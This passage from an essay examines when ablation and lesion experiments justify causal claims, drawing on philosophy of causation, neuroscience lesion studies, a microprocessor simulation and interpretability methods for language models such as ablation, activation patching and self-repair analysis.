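Nothing inside the radio changes between these rows. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. A claim that one component is more specific than another should therefore include the distribution. For questions about how a model normally behaves, the natural choice is the distribution of states that its components take on ordinary prompts. A component that never changes under that distribution has a specificity of 0 bits, even if the model collapses without it.

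How a test scores the outcome also affects how specific a cause appears. If the experimenter records only "sound" or "silence", the dial carries no information about the outcome. If the score is "right station" or "wrong station", no control can carry more than 1 bit. With one right station and the set always on, the dial carries 0.81 bits. The switch carries the full 1 bit if it is on and off equally often while the dial stays at the right station. Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong also reduce outcomes to two values, so they can make a control that selects among many answers look no more specific than a switch.

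Removing a component also hides any difference between its normal states. If the dial is part of the radio's circuit, cutting it out reduces reception to 0, just as removing the switch does. The ablation results would be identical even though the two parts do very different jobs. Only turning the dial from one working position to another would reveal the difference.

### The dispute over causes and conditions

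In his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produce it, and that there is no philosophical basis for calling one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions. The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view in the 1970s. Roughly, he held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. The oxygen and the match are therefore both causes of a fire. Lewis thought people had reasons for calling one of them "the" cause, but he left those reasons out of his theory.

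In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined why people call one necessary condition the cause and treat the others as mere conditions. People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, or somebody's deliberate act. Oxygen is normally present in a house, so it counts as a mere condition of a house fire. If a fire broke out because oxygen leaked into a factory process that has to exclude it, the leak would count as the cause.

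Experiments have since found that people count broken rules, as well as rare events, as "abnormal". Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist's supply of pens, which administrative staff were allowed to take and professors were not. A professor and an administrator each took a pen, and the receptionist ran out. Most people said the professor had caused the problem and the administrator had not.

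This research describes how people choose which condition to call the cause, but leaves open whether they choose correctly. It may also explain why ablations are so persuasive. In an ablated run, the component's absence is abnormal, so people naturally say it caused the failure. That doesn't mean the component's presence explains why an ordinary run succeeds, where it is as normal as oxygen in a house.

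Expertise can also reverse the choice. Pearl notes that epidemiologists would treat oxygen as modifying the match's effect. To a chemist, fire is oxidation, so oxygen is the active agent and the match only supplies the heat to start the reaction.

Mackie says that the question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete until somebody specifies a causal field, the range of cases that the cause is supposed to divide. If the field is human beings in general, the virus is the cause because it separates those who get influenza from those who do not. If the field is people already exposed to the virus, the virus is part of the background, and the cause has to be something that differs among them, such as immunity.

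#### Bourrat against Calcott

A narrower dispute is over whether a formula can distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones once the question is fixed. The philosopher Brett Calcott argued that comparing the bits carried by two causes cannot do this. He proposed holding one cause fixed, measuring what the other does, and then asking how the fixed cause controls that relationship.

A car radio with two preset buttons illustrates Calcott's idea. Each button can hold any of four stations. If the owner has assigned news to one button and jazz to the other, the choice of button determines which of the two plays, which is 1 bit of information and leaves no uncertainty. Calcott calls this exact control "precision" and classes the button as permissive because its control depends on a setup that could have been different. The programming is instructive because it determines what the buttons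 do. There are 16 ways to assign the stations, so if all are equally likely, the programming carries 4 bits about the buttons' functions.

Comparing the two causes by varying the programming and the buttons together would hide the button's effect. The choice of button would carry 0 bits of information about the station, because either button is equally likely to hold any of the four stations. Yet the choice of button has perfect control over the station in every car where the buttons hold different stations.

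Bourrat objects that Calcott has overlooked half of what Woodward meant by specificity. Besides fine control, Woodward described a one-to-one relation, in which each state of the cause leads to one state of the effect and each state of the effect comes from one state of the cause. Calcott's precision covers only the first half of that relation. If ten different chemicals all produce the same tissue, each determines the outcome exactly, but the relation is far from one-to-one. Bourrat adds together the uncertainty that remains in each direction and divides by the total uncertainty in the pair:

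[H(Y | X̂) + H(X̂ | Y)] / H(X̂, Y)

H stands for uncertainty in bits. A score of 0 means a perfect one-to-one relation. Bourrat then classes a cause as instructive if it both carries more bits and has a lower score than its rival. With the radio on half the time, the results depend on the number of stations:

| Stations | Switch: bits | Dial: bits | Switch: score | Dial: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
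| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The dial passes both tests only with about ten stations or more. Bourrat concedes that the distinction "loses its appeal" below that number.

Bourrat is right that precision captures only half of a one-to-one relation, but the replacement measure has a more serious weakness, because the dial of an eight-station radio determines the station just as surely as the dial of a sixteen-station one. The threshold also changes with the share of time the radio is on. Calcott (2019), in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, replies that Bourrat conflates the distinction with others that are not equivalent to it, and that Bourrat gives no good reason to think the measure tracks what biologists care about. The first objection has some merit, since biologists have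 used "permissive" for both a background condition like oxygen and a trigger like Spemann and Mangold's transplant, which are different things.

Researchers probably do not need to settle which formula is best to make claims about AI systems. Once a researcher has specified which outcomes to compare, which states each component can take and how often it takes them, how much each component controls the outcome is a matter of fact. Mill's point still applies to those choices, which depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

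### Where the inference fails

The inference "without X no Y, therefore X explains Y" can be broken into four steps:

1. When an experimenter removes X, Y no longer occurs.
2. X is therefore necessary for Y.
3. If X is necessary for Y in this sense, X is a cause of Y.
4. X therefore explains Y.

The first step is an observation, which can be wrong if, for example, the scoring program misreads damaged output. The second step follows only if the removal changed nothing but X and the cases tested represent the ones the claim covers. For example, a component that is necessary for refusals on 500 English prompts may not be necessary for refusals in Welsh.

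The third step would fail if the evidence were only an association, but removing a component is an intervention. If Y disappears because X is gone, X is a cause of Y in the minimal sense that changing X changed Y. Mill and Lewis would agree, as would anyone who counts oxygen as a cause of fire.

The inference fails at the fourth step because "explains Y" is ambiguous. X may explain why Y occurred rather than what would have happened without X. But people usually want to know why Y occurred rather than another outcome the intact system could have produced, and X cannot explain that if it was present in the same state for both outcomes. For example, the switch explains why the radio is playing music rather than silent, but not why it is playing music rather than the news.

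Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests and none of 100 harmless ones. Component A is in the same state on every prompt, and removing it stops the model from refusing anything. A's probability of necessity (PN) is 1, because every refusal depended on it. But in normal use, A's state gives 0 bits of information about whether the model will refuse, while the harmfulness of the request gives 1 bit. "The model refused because of A" is therefore true when the comparison is with the model without A, but false as an explanation of why the model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones.

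In a second model with the same refusal record, component B is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, and the model refuses when B is high. Removing B also reduces refusals from 100 to 0, so the ablation results for A and B are identical. The results differ when the experimenter gives each component the state it had on the opposite kind of request. This changes nothing for A, because its state was the same for both kinds, but for B it makes the model refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones.

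The opposite inference, "Y still occurs without X, so X does not explain Y", also fails. In Mackie's example, a short circuit caused a house fire, even though an overturned stove could have started one without it.

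## Lesion experiments on brains and a microprocessor

Long before anyone ablated a language model, neuroscientists were damaging parts of the brain to find out what those parts do. A lesion destroys tissue permanently, while newer methods silence it for milliseconds to days. It is hard to check whether an inference from damage to function is correct, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by experimenting on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

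### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the 6502, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that computes the state of each one. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time in simulation and checked whether the processor could still boot Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

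Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits such as adders, which sum binary digits, and the processor uses the same circuits for any program it reads from memory. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while booting. Removing a transistor that this instruction needs would stop Donkey Kong and neither of the other two, but it would also stop a fourth game that used the instruction. Whether the transistor seemed specific to Donkey Kong would therefore depend on which games the experimenters had picked.

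The interventions were perfect, because the simulated chip is deterministic, each removal affected exactly one transistor, and the other transistors could not change to compensate. They showed that Donkey Kong does not boot without certain transistors. It is a mistake to infer from this what those transistors do, because booting a game requires many operations to go right, and a failure to boot gives little information about which one failed. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

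The 1,565 removals without effect are also ambiguous. A transistor that a game doesn't need for booting may still be necessary later in play.

### When silencing and removal disagree

Brains are harder to study this way because the undamaged parts can change after an injury. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed how much these changes matter by both silencing and destroying Nif, a brain area in zebra finches. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the bird's song.

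After the experimenters injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the Nif of five birds, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected just above Nif had no effect, so the change in song was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. Although these results suggested that Nif was essential for song, five birds with permanent lesions of Nif sang much as before when they resumed singing two days after surgery.

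To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC before and after destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's spontaneous activity fell immediately and recovered over the following hours. Their songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third.

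Nif's input had apparently kept HVC active enough to work, without supplying information HVC needed for the song. In a computer simulation, HVC could recover if its neurons became more excitable after losing that input. Otchy and colleagues therefore consider Nif's role in song permissive. They found a similar mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats with permanent lesions there still had the skill when tested 5–10 days later.

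*Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (Hong, Lacefield and colleagues, 2018) reports that trained mice needed practice to recover their performance after losing barrel cortex, the area that receives signals from the whiskers. The task was to detect a pole with one whisker and release a lever for water. Silencing the area's excitatory neurons with light in ten mice blocked about 95% of the neurons' activity and made the mice less accurate, though still better than chance. Eleven mice that had barrel cortex surgically removed did badly the next day, but by the second session they were as good as before. Mice that lost the area before training learned the task about as fast as intact mice.

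Another eight mice rested for three days after the operation. They still did badly in their first session and then improved, so time alone had not been enough for them to recover. Hong and colleagues note that practice might have helped the songbirds recover too, through their failed attempts at singing.

The mice may have recovered because another area had access to the same information and took over, or because the sudden loss of barrel cortex had temporarily disrupted an area that normally performed the task. Hong and colleagues found that additional damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, prevented recovery. This fits both explanations, because the striatum could be either the replacement or the area that had always performed the task.

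The result may also be specific to detection. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* reports that mice need an intact barrel cortex to perform normally when distinguishing openings of different widths.

Removing two brain areas together can reveal that each can replace the other. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives an example from primate eye movements. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes the eyes move. Destroying one area causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Either area can produce eye movements without the other, just as either the short circuit or the overturned stove could start the house fire in Mackie's example.

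### A three-stage test

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, developed a test that combines the two methods and applied it to the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice. The mice had learned to lick a spout when a striped patch appeared on a screen, and the experimenters varied the patch's contrast to find each mouse's detection threshold. A higher threshold means worse vision. Neurons in V1 carried a light-sensitive protein, so the experimenters could silence them with blue light and restore their activity by switching the light off.

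**Intermittent silencing.** For six daily sessions, the light silenced V1 on a third of the trials, coming on shortly before the patch could appear. Thresholds were much higher on those trials. This shows that V1 matters for the task, but brief silencing had also shown that Nif matters for song.

**Persistent silencing.** On a transition day, the light stayed on continuously for half a session, and the mice were about as impaired as they had been under intermittent silencing. For the next six days, the light stayed on throughout each session, which lasted about an hour. By the sixth of these days the mice had recovered, with thresholds not significantly different from those on trials without silencing. It is unclear how quickly they recovered, because the preprint's main text puts the recovery on the first full day, but the p-values in one of its figure legends imply that the mice had not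 yet recovered by then.

The experimenters then went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, and the impairment returned. It was already detectable in the half-session when they switched. By the fourth full day, thresholds on silenced trials were about the same as at the end of the first stage.

The third stage is the one that distinguishes between the explanations:

| Stage | If V1 is permissive | If V1 is the default source of information | Result |
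|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | Impairment | Impairment | Impairment |
| Persistent | Recovery, as another area adjusts to losing V1's input | Recovery, as the mice learn to use another source | Recovery |
| Intermittent again | No impairment, because the other area no longer needs V1 | Impairment, because the mice rely on V1 again | Impairment |

If V1 were permissive, as Nif is in song, it would keep some other area active enough to detect the patch, and that area would learn to work without V1 during the second stage. Brief silencing in the third stage should then have had no effect. The same would be true if the mice had permanently switched to another source of information. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive: mice normally use its information, can use another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough, and return to V1 when it is available again.

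They also considered whether the other area could have adjusted during the second stage and then lost that adjustment before the third. If so, the adjustment should also have worn off between the sessions of the second stage, because V1 was active then, and the mice would have started each session badly. But their hit rates in the first fifth of a session were similar to those at the end of the previous one.

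### Is visual cortex really instructive?

This check could miss an adjustment that takes only a few minutes, since a fifth of a session is about 11 minutes. Some compensation is much faster than HVC's recovery, which took hours. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) silenced small groups of neurons in a motion-sensitive visual area while two monkeys judged which way dots were moving. The effect on the monkeys' choices faded over tens of minutes, and it largely disappeared on trials where the dots and the silencing lasted more than 350 milliseconds.

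If an area that depends on V1's input could adjust this quickly, all the results in the table could occur even if V1 were permissive. The mice performed poorly during their first half-session of continuous light, which counts against this explanation unless the area adjusted faster with practice. Recording from the areas that receive V1's signals could help settle the question, as it did in the songbirds, but Quintana and colleagues recorded only from V1.

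The silencing was also incomplete. The light reduced V1's response to the strongest patches by 83% when used intermittently and by 76% when used continuously, so the mice might have learned to use the remaining activity. In that case V1 would still be instructive, and the recovery would not show that another area had taken over. Seven mice with surgical lesions of V1 also recovered substantially, though incompletely, which suggests that other areas can do at least part of the task.

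In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) warn that animals may notice when a brain area is silenced and change their strategy. Quintana and colleagues shielded the mice's eyes from the light, and similar light had no effect on four mice without the light-sensitive protein. Even with these precautions, a mouse could still notice the change in its vision and become less willing to lick.

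On balance, the evidence favours V1 as the default source. Recovery alone would not have shown whether V1 was permissive or instructive because, as Slonina and colleagues point out, other circuits can take over from an instructive area. The return of the impairment in the third stage is better evidence, but it still comes from switching V1 off. A more direct test would be to change the information V1 provides and check whether the mouse's response changes to match.

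Fetsch and colleagues came closer to this by silencing neurons that prefer the same direction of motion. When they suppressed activity by more than about 45%, the monkeys chose that direction less often. If the neurons had only kept other areas active, silencing them should have made the monkeys less accurate in general, without biasing their errors toward the opposite direction. The bias suggests that the balance of activity between groups of neurons helps determine which direction the monkey reports.

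### Should neuroscientists stop saying "necessary and sufficient"?

Neuroscientists often sum up silencing and stimulation experiments by calling a brain area necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, Grace Lindsay argues that these terms don't fit complex systems. One of her examples is the claim that a brainstem structure is necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice. Activating the structure cannot produce a cry without working lungs and vocal cords, so the structure is not logically sufficient.

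Omitting the lungs may be harmless, but Lindsay thinks the same problem arises inside the brain, where researchers rarely know all the conditions a behaviour requires. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit works. Activating an area might therefore produce a behaviour in one experiment but not in another with a slightly different set-up, and the two teams would disagree about whether the area is sufficient for the behaviour. She also objects that researchers who use the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" treat a behaviour as a thing with a list of conditions, when it is a process with many interacting parts. She would prefer them to build models that reproduce this process and the ways it can change.

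The microprocessor study suggests that such models are not enough either. Jonas and Kording had a simulator that reproduced the chip's behaviour and that they could alter freely, but their lesion results still did not explain how the chip worked.

Researchers still have good reason to make claims of necessity and sufficiency if they state the conditions, because such claims are easy to test and can turn out to be false. For example, mice learned the pole task without barrel cortex, so the area is not necessary for learning it. Lindsay herself considers lesion and stimulation experiments useful and says that sufficiency is always conditional. Slonina and colleagues recommend stimulation experiments as a complement to silencing, because they can show whether particular patterns of activity change an animal's choices. Lindsay also mentions a proposal to replace the two terms with "indispensable"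 and "inducing". These words sound less like formal logic, but anyone who calls an area indispensable still needs to specify the task, the animals and how long the area was silent.

### From brains to artificial networks

Artificial networks are more like the microprocessor than the brain because researchers can make an exact change, undo it completely and repeat the experiment. They can also record every later activation, which makes it much easier to check whether removing one component has disrupted another.

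But a frozen model's parameters are fixed, so it doesn't adapt between trials. Although later layers may partly compensate for a missing component within a single pass, this compensation doesn't improve over repeated trials. If the three-stage test used the same prompts and silenced the component in the same way throughout, the second stage would reproduce the impairment from the first.

This makes ablations easier to repeat, but it also prevents the kind of recovery that revealed Nif's permissive role. Suppose a component gives later layers a constant input that they need to function, but no information about the prompt. Those layers cannot adjust to its absence as HVC did, so the component will look essential however long the experiment lasts. Researchers could train the model further with the component missing to see whether it recovers. Like Hong and colleagues, they would then have to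 work out whether the original mechanism had started working again or another had replaced it.

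## Switching off parts of a trained model

To ablate a component of a trained model, a researcher overwrites its output while the model processes a prompt. Most software does this with a hook, a short function that intercepts an activation at a chosen point. The researcher then compares this run with an ordinary run on the same prompt and averages the difference over many prompts.

Two details can change the result completely: which numbers replace the component's output, and where exactly the hook intercepts it.

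### What to put in the component's place

Switching off a component means replacing its output with some value, because later layers still need input from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements and adds a new one, the last in this table.

| Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component contributes nothing, not even what it contributes on every prompt? |
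| Its average over a set of prompts | How much does the model rely on the way the component varies across those prompts? |
| Its value on a random prompt | What happens if the component carries information about the wrong prompt? |
| Its value on a matched prompt | How much does the model rely on what differs between the two prompts? |
| The constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the component? |

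Component A, from the earlier example, was in the same state on every prompt, but removing it stopped all refusals. If A always outputs 5, replacing its output with zero stops the refusals, but replacing it with the average changes nothing, because the average is 5. Component B, which was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, loses its information under either replacement. Comparing the two replacements is therefore a quick check for whether a component is a precondition. But the check depends on which prompts supply the average. If they are all harmful, B's average is high, so the model keeps refusing and B looks like a precondition too.

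A replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. If a later layer has learned to subtract the 5 that A always supplies, replacing A's output with zero leaves −5, and the layers after it may produce nonsense. Replacing a value with its average can cause the same problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a combination that never occurs.

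Li and Janson's optimal ablation looks for the constant a* that keeps the model closest to its normal output:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The best constant is the value of a that gives the lowest average L. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than this constant, because the expected loss from drawing replacements at random is an average of the losses of the constants drawn, and none of those is lower than the best constant's. Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond this minimum to spoofing.

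They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 17.7% as much as substituting a value from a random prompt and 33.0% as much as substituting the average. By their definition, most of the damage from the usual methods was spoofing.

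Optimal ablation measures only the information a component provides. Replacing component A's output with the constant 5 does no damage, so A would score zero even though the model cannot refuse without it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner of the opposite class, such as a true statement with a false one. If m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the prompt itself, and v is the replacement, then:

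dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint and so removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting its output to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. On the false statement it gives +2, which doubles the normal signal. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes the model towards "false" on both statements instead of removing its signal. A researcher would think the neuron essential after testing only true statements, or harmful after testing only false ones.

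### Patching in both directions

Activation patching usually takes its replacement from a matched prompt. Take the Eiffel Tower prompt, which the model completes with "Paris", and the Colosseum prompt, which it completes with "Rome". A researcher calls the Eiffel Tower prompt clean and the other corrupted, and can then move an activation in either direction:

- **Restoring (or "denoising")** puts one clean activation into the corrupted run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation is sufficient to bring the answer back when everything else is corrupted.
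- **Corrupting (or "noising")** puts one corrupted activation into the clean run. If "Paris" disappears, the clean activation was necessary to keep the answer when everything else was intact.

Corrupting components and restoring them can pick out different parts of a model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit that responds to the phrase "Nobel Peace". An attention head brings information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds if both words are present. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the circuit. Restoring the neuron repairs it, but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

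If two components could each produce the answer alone, the results would be reversed:

| How two components combine | Corrupting one of them | Restoring one of them |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | Answer lost | Answer still missing |
| Either one is enough | Answer unchanged | Answer restored |

Neither direction shows that a component is the only mechanism. A component that restores the answer may be one of several that could, or it may be late in the network and only pass on what earlier components computed. For instance, restoring the entire output of the last layer always brings back the answer, but this doesn't show that the last layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location.

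If corrupting a component stops the model from producing the answer, the model needed that component on that prompt. It may use another mechanism on other prompts, and it may need many other components just as much. Joshi and colleagues apply the same caution to claims about circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task.

Patching between matched prompts also misses whatever the prompts have in common. A component that represents the need for a city name has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Excluding such preconditions is useful for explaining why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome", but it means patching can't give a complete list of what the answer requires.

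### An audit of head ablations in GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how easily an ablation can remove the wrong thing. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, and each head produces a list of numbers. The layer joins the 12 lists end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs together. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its list before this multiplication. While auditing an existing program, Huang found that it zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the multiplication, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

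Huang compared the two methods on a type of copying task that researchers associate with induction heads. Each prompt gives four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones. The two methods had no heads in common among their five most important. The mistake is hard to notice because the misplaced hook still changes the model's output, so the results look plausible.

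#### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

Huang also gave the model 200 additions of numbers up to 20. It got none right, so a floor effect would have hidden any harm from an ablation. The model scored 99.5% on copying, where removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its top choice.

To avoid both problems, Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −7.44 nats on arithmetic and −0.83 nats on copying. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts, then measured their effects on another 100. Reusing the first 100 prompts would have exaggerated the heads' importance, since some would have been chosen partly by luck.

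An effect is also hard to interpret without knowing what happens when other heads are removed. Huang therefore used matched controls, which are ablations of parts similar in number and position to the selected ones but not thought to matter. One control removed five heads chosen at random from the whole model, and the other removed five chosen at random from the same layers as the selected heads.

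| Heads | Average loss of log-probability per head removed |
|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 nats |
| Five random heads | 0.029 nats |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 nats |

None of the 1,000 draws for either control had as large an effect as the selected heads (p = 0.001). An increase in loss of 0.412 nats reduces the probability of the right word by about a third.

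The selected heads may be specific to copying, or removing them may harm the model in general. To distinguish these possibilities, Huang subtracted the effect of removing each set of heads on arithmetic from its effect on copying, and again compared the selected heads with random ones. A larger run on GPT-2 small, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, weakened the evidence. The same procedure gave a much clearer difference in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2.

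| Run | Effect on copying minus effect on arithmetic | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 prompts per task | 0.139 nats | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 prompts per task | 0.056 nats | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 prompts per task | 0.492 nats | 0.001 |

General disruption is a plausible explanation for GPT-2 small, because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and all later layers build on their output. Arithmetic is also a poor test of specificity. The model gives the right sum a probability of roughly 0.06%, so an ablation that changes this number may not have affected any arithmetic. A task the model can do would have been a better comparison.

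#### How far up the ladder the evidence goes

Huang ranks causal claims about a component from weakest to strongest:

1. **Correlation:** its activity varies with the behaviour.
2. **Decodability:** its activity can be used to predict the behaviour.
3. **Intervention effect:** changing it changes the behaviour.
4. **Specific causal contribution:** changing it affects this behaviour more than others.
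5. **Mechanistic role:** there is an account of what it computes.

Huang claims only an intervention effect for the five heads in GPT-2 small. Even that claim needs qualifying, because all the ablations used zeros, which Li and Janson found to be the most damaging replacement. The controls used zeros too, so the selected heads are more sensitive to zeroing than other heads. Huang did not test whether this difference would remain if each head's output were replaced with its average instead.

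### Causes that single ablations miss

Huang removed one head at a time, as most studies do. Removing heads singly can miss a cause that has a substitute, like the short circuit in Mackie's house fire when the stove has also fallen over. Mueller uses a standard philosophical example of overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have shattered it. Two neurons can likewise overdetermine a third neuron's activation if both push it towards its maximum, since it stays near the maximum when only one of them is removed.

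In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that the effects of components usually add up, so each component's share can be measured. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) supports this view. It examines models that process images and text, in cases where an image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases no head could change the answer alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

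Yet removing a single head reduced the lead of the answer that head favoured by 0.2 to 1.7 points in the models' raw scores. Counting only changed answers would make these heads look irrelevant, but a graded measure would detect their effect.

Graded measures don't help if two components are fully redundant. Removing both together would reveal their effect, but there are many combinations to test. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that removes the most important component, then looks for the most important one remaining. This can fail at the first step, because neither of two redundant components has any effect until the other is removed.

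His other remedy is to switch a component on where it is inactive, as well as off where it is active, and count it as a cause if either changes the behaviour. Billy's rock would pass this test, because it breaks the bottle when nobody else is throwing. One way to switch a component on is to restore its activation in a corrupted run, and Mueller extends this idea to cases without matched prompts.

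#### When a cause of a cause is not a cause

In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, so he ducks, and he survives because he ducked. But he would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so his survival does not depend on it. Similarly, one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first having any net effect on the output.

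An ablation study that keeps only components with an effect on the output will therefore miss some of the components involved. Mueller found this problem in an earlier analysis of a small Pythia model. One part of the model continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after "1", "2" and "3". The published circuit included this part but nothing that fed into it. When he measured effects on that part instead of on the final prediction, he found earlier parts that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

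### Self-repair

Sometimes later components seem to compensate for one that has been removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. They found this in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so favours networks with backups, which means dropout cannot explain the result.

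In the well-known case of the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that after the main name movers were removed, a group of backup heads raised the log-odds of the right name by 1.68, compared with 0.39 for all other heads. Mueller calls this preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Ablation easily identifies the main heads, but it identifies the backups only if the main heads have already been removed.

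*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy. Some of the self-repair came from "erasure" neurons, which cancel some of what earlier components wrote.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such cancelling is the general explanation, and that nothing switches on when a component is removed. Suppose a component raises the log-odds of the right answer by 3, and a later component, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 1.5. Without the first component, the counterweight has nothing to subtract, so the log-odds fall by 1.5 rather than 3. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, even though it appears to repair half the damage.

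In this example, the ablation correctly measures the component's total effect, 1.5, but underestimates its direct effect, 3. Anyone who claims that self-repair hides a component's importance should therefore specify whether "importance" means the total or the direct effect.

#### Testing for counterweights

A backup that switches on would do nothing until the main component was weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to every change. Removing the component entirely cannot tell them apart, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons responsible for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a range of doses and measured how much 81 later units (neurons and other directions in the network) contributed to the verdict. If the later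 units respond in proportion, each one's contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, which makes them counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which passed the core's signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where they explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

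This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair, though not necessarily all of it, is present before any ablation. The 81 units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Three of the heads on the name task did not fit the rule. The tests at half doses show only that the response is smooth, and other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

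### Directions that matter only when someone patches them

Injecting a value can produce a behaviour by a route that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch only part of an activation. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often suspect that a concept corresponds to one direction in that space, and patch the activation only along that direction.

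Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

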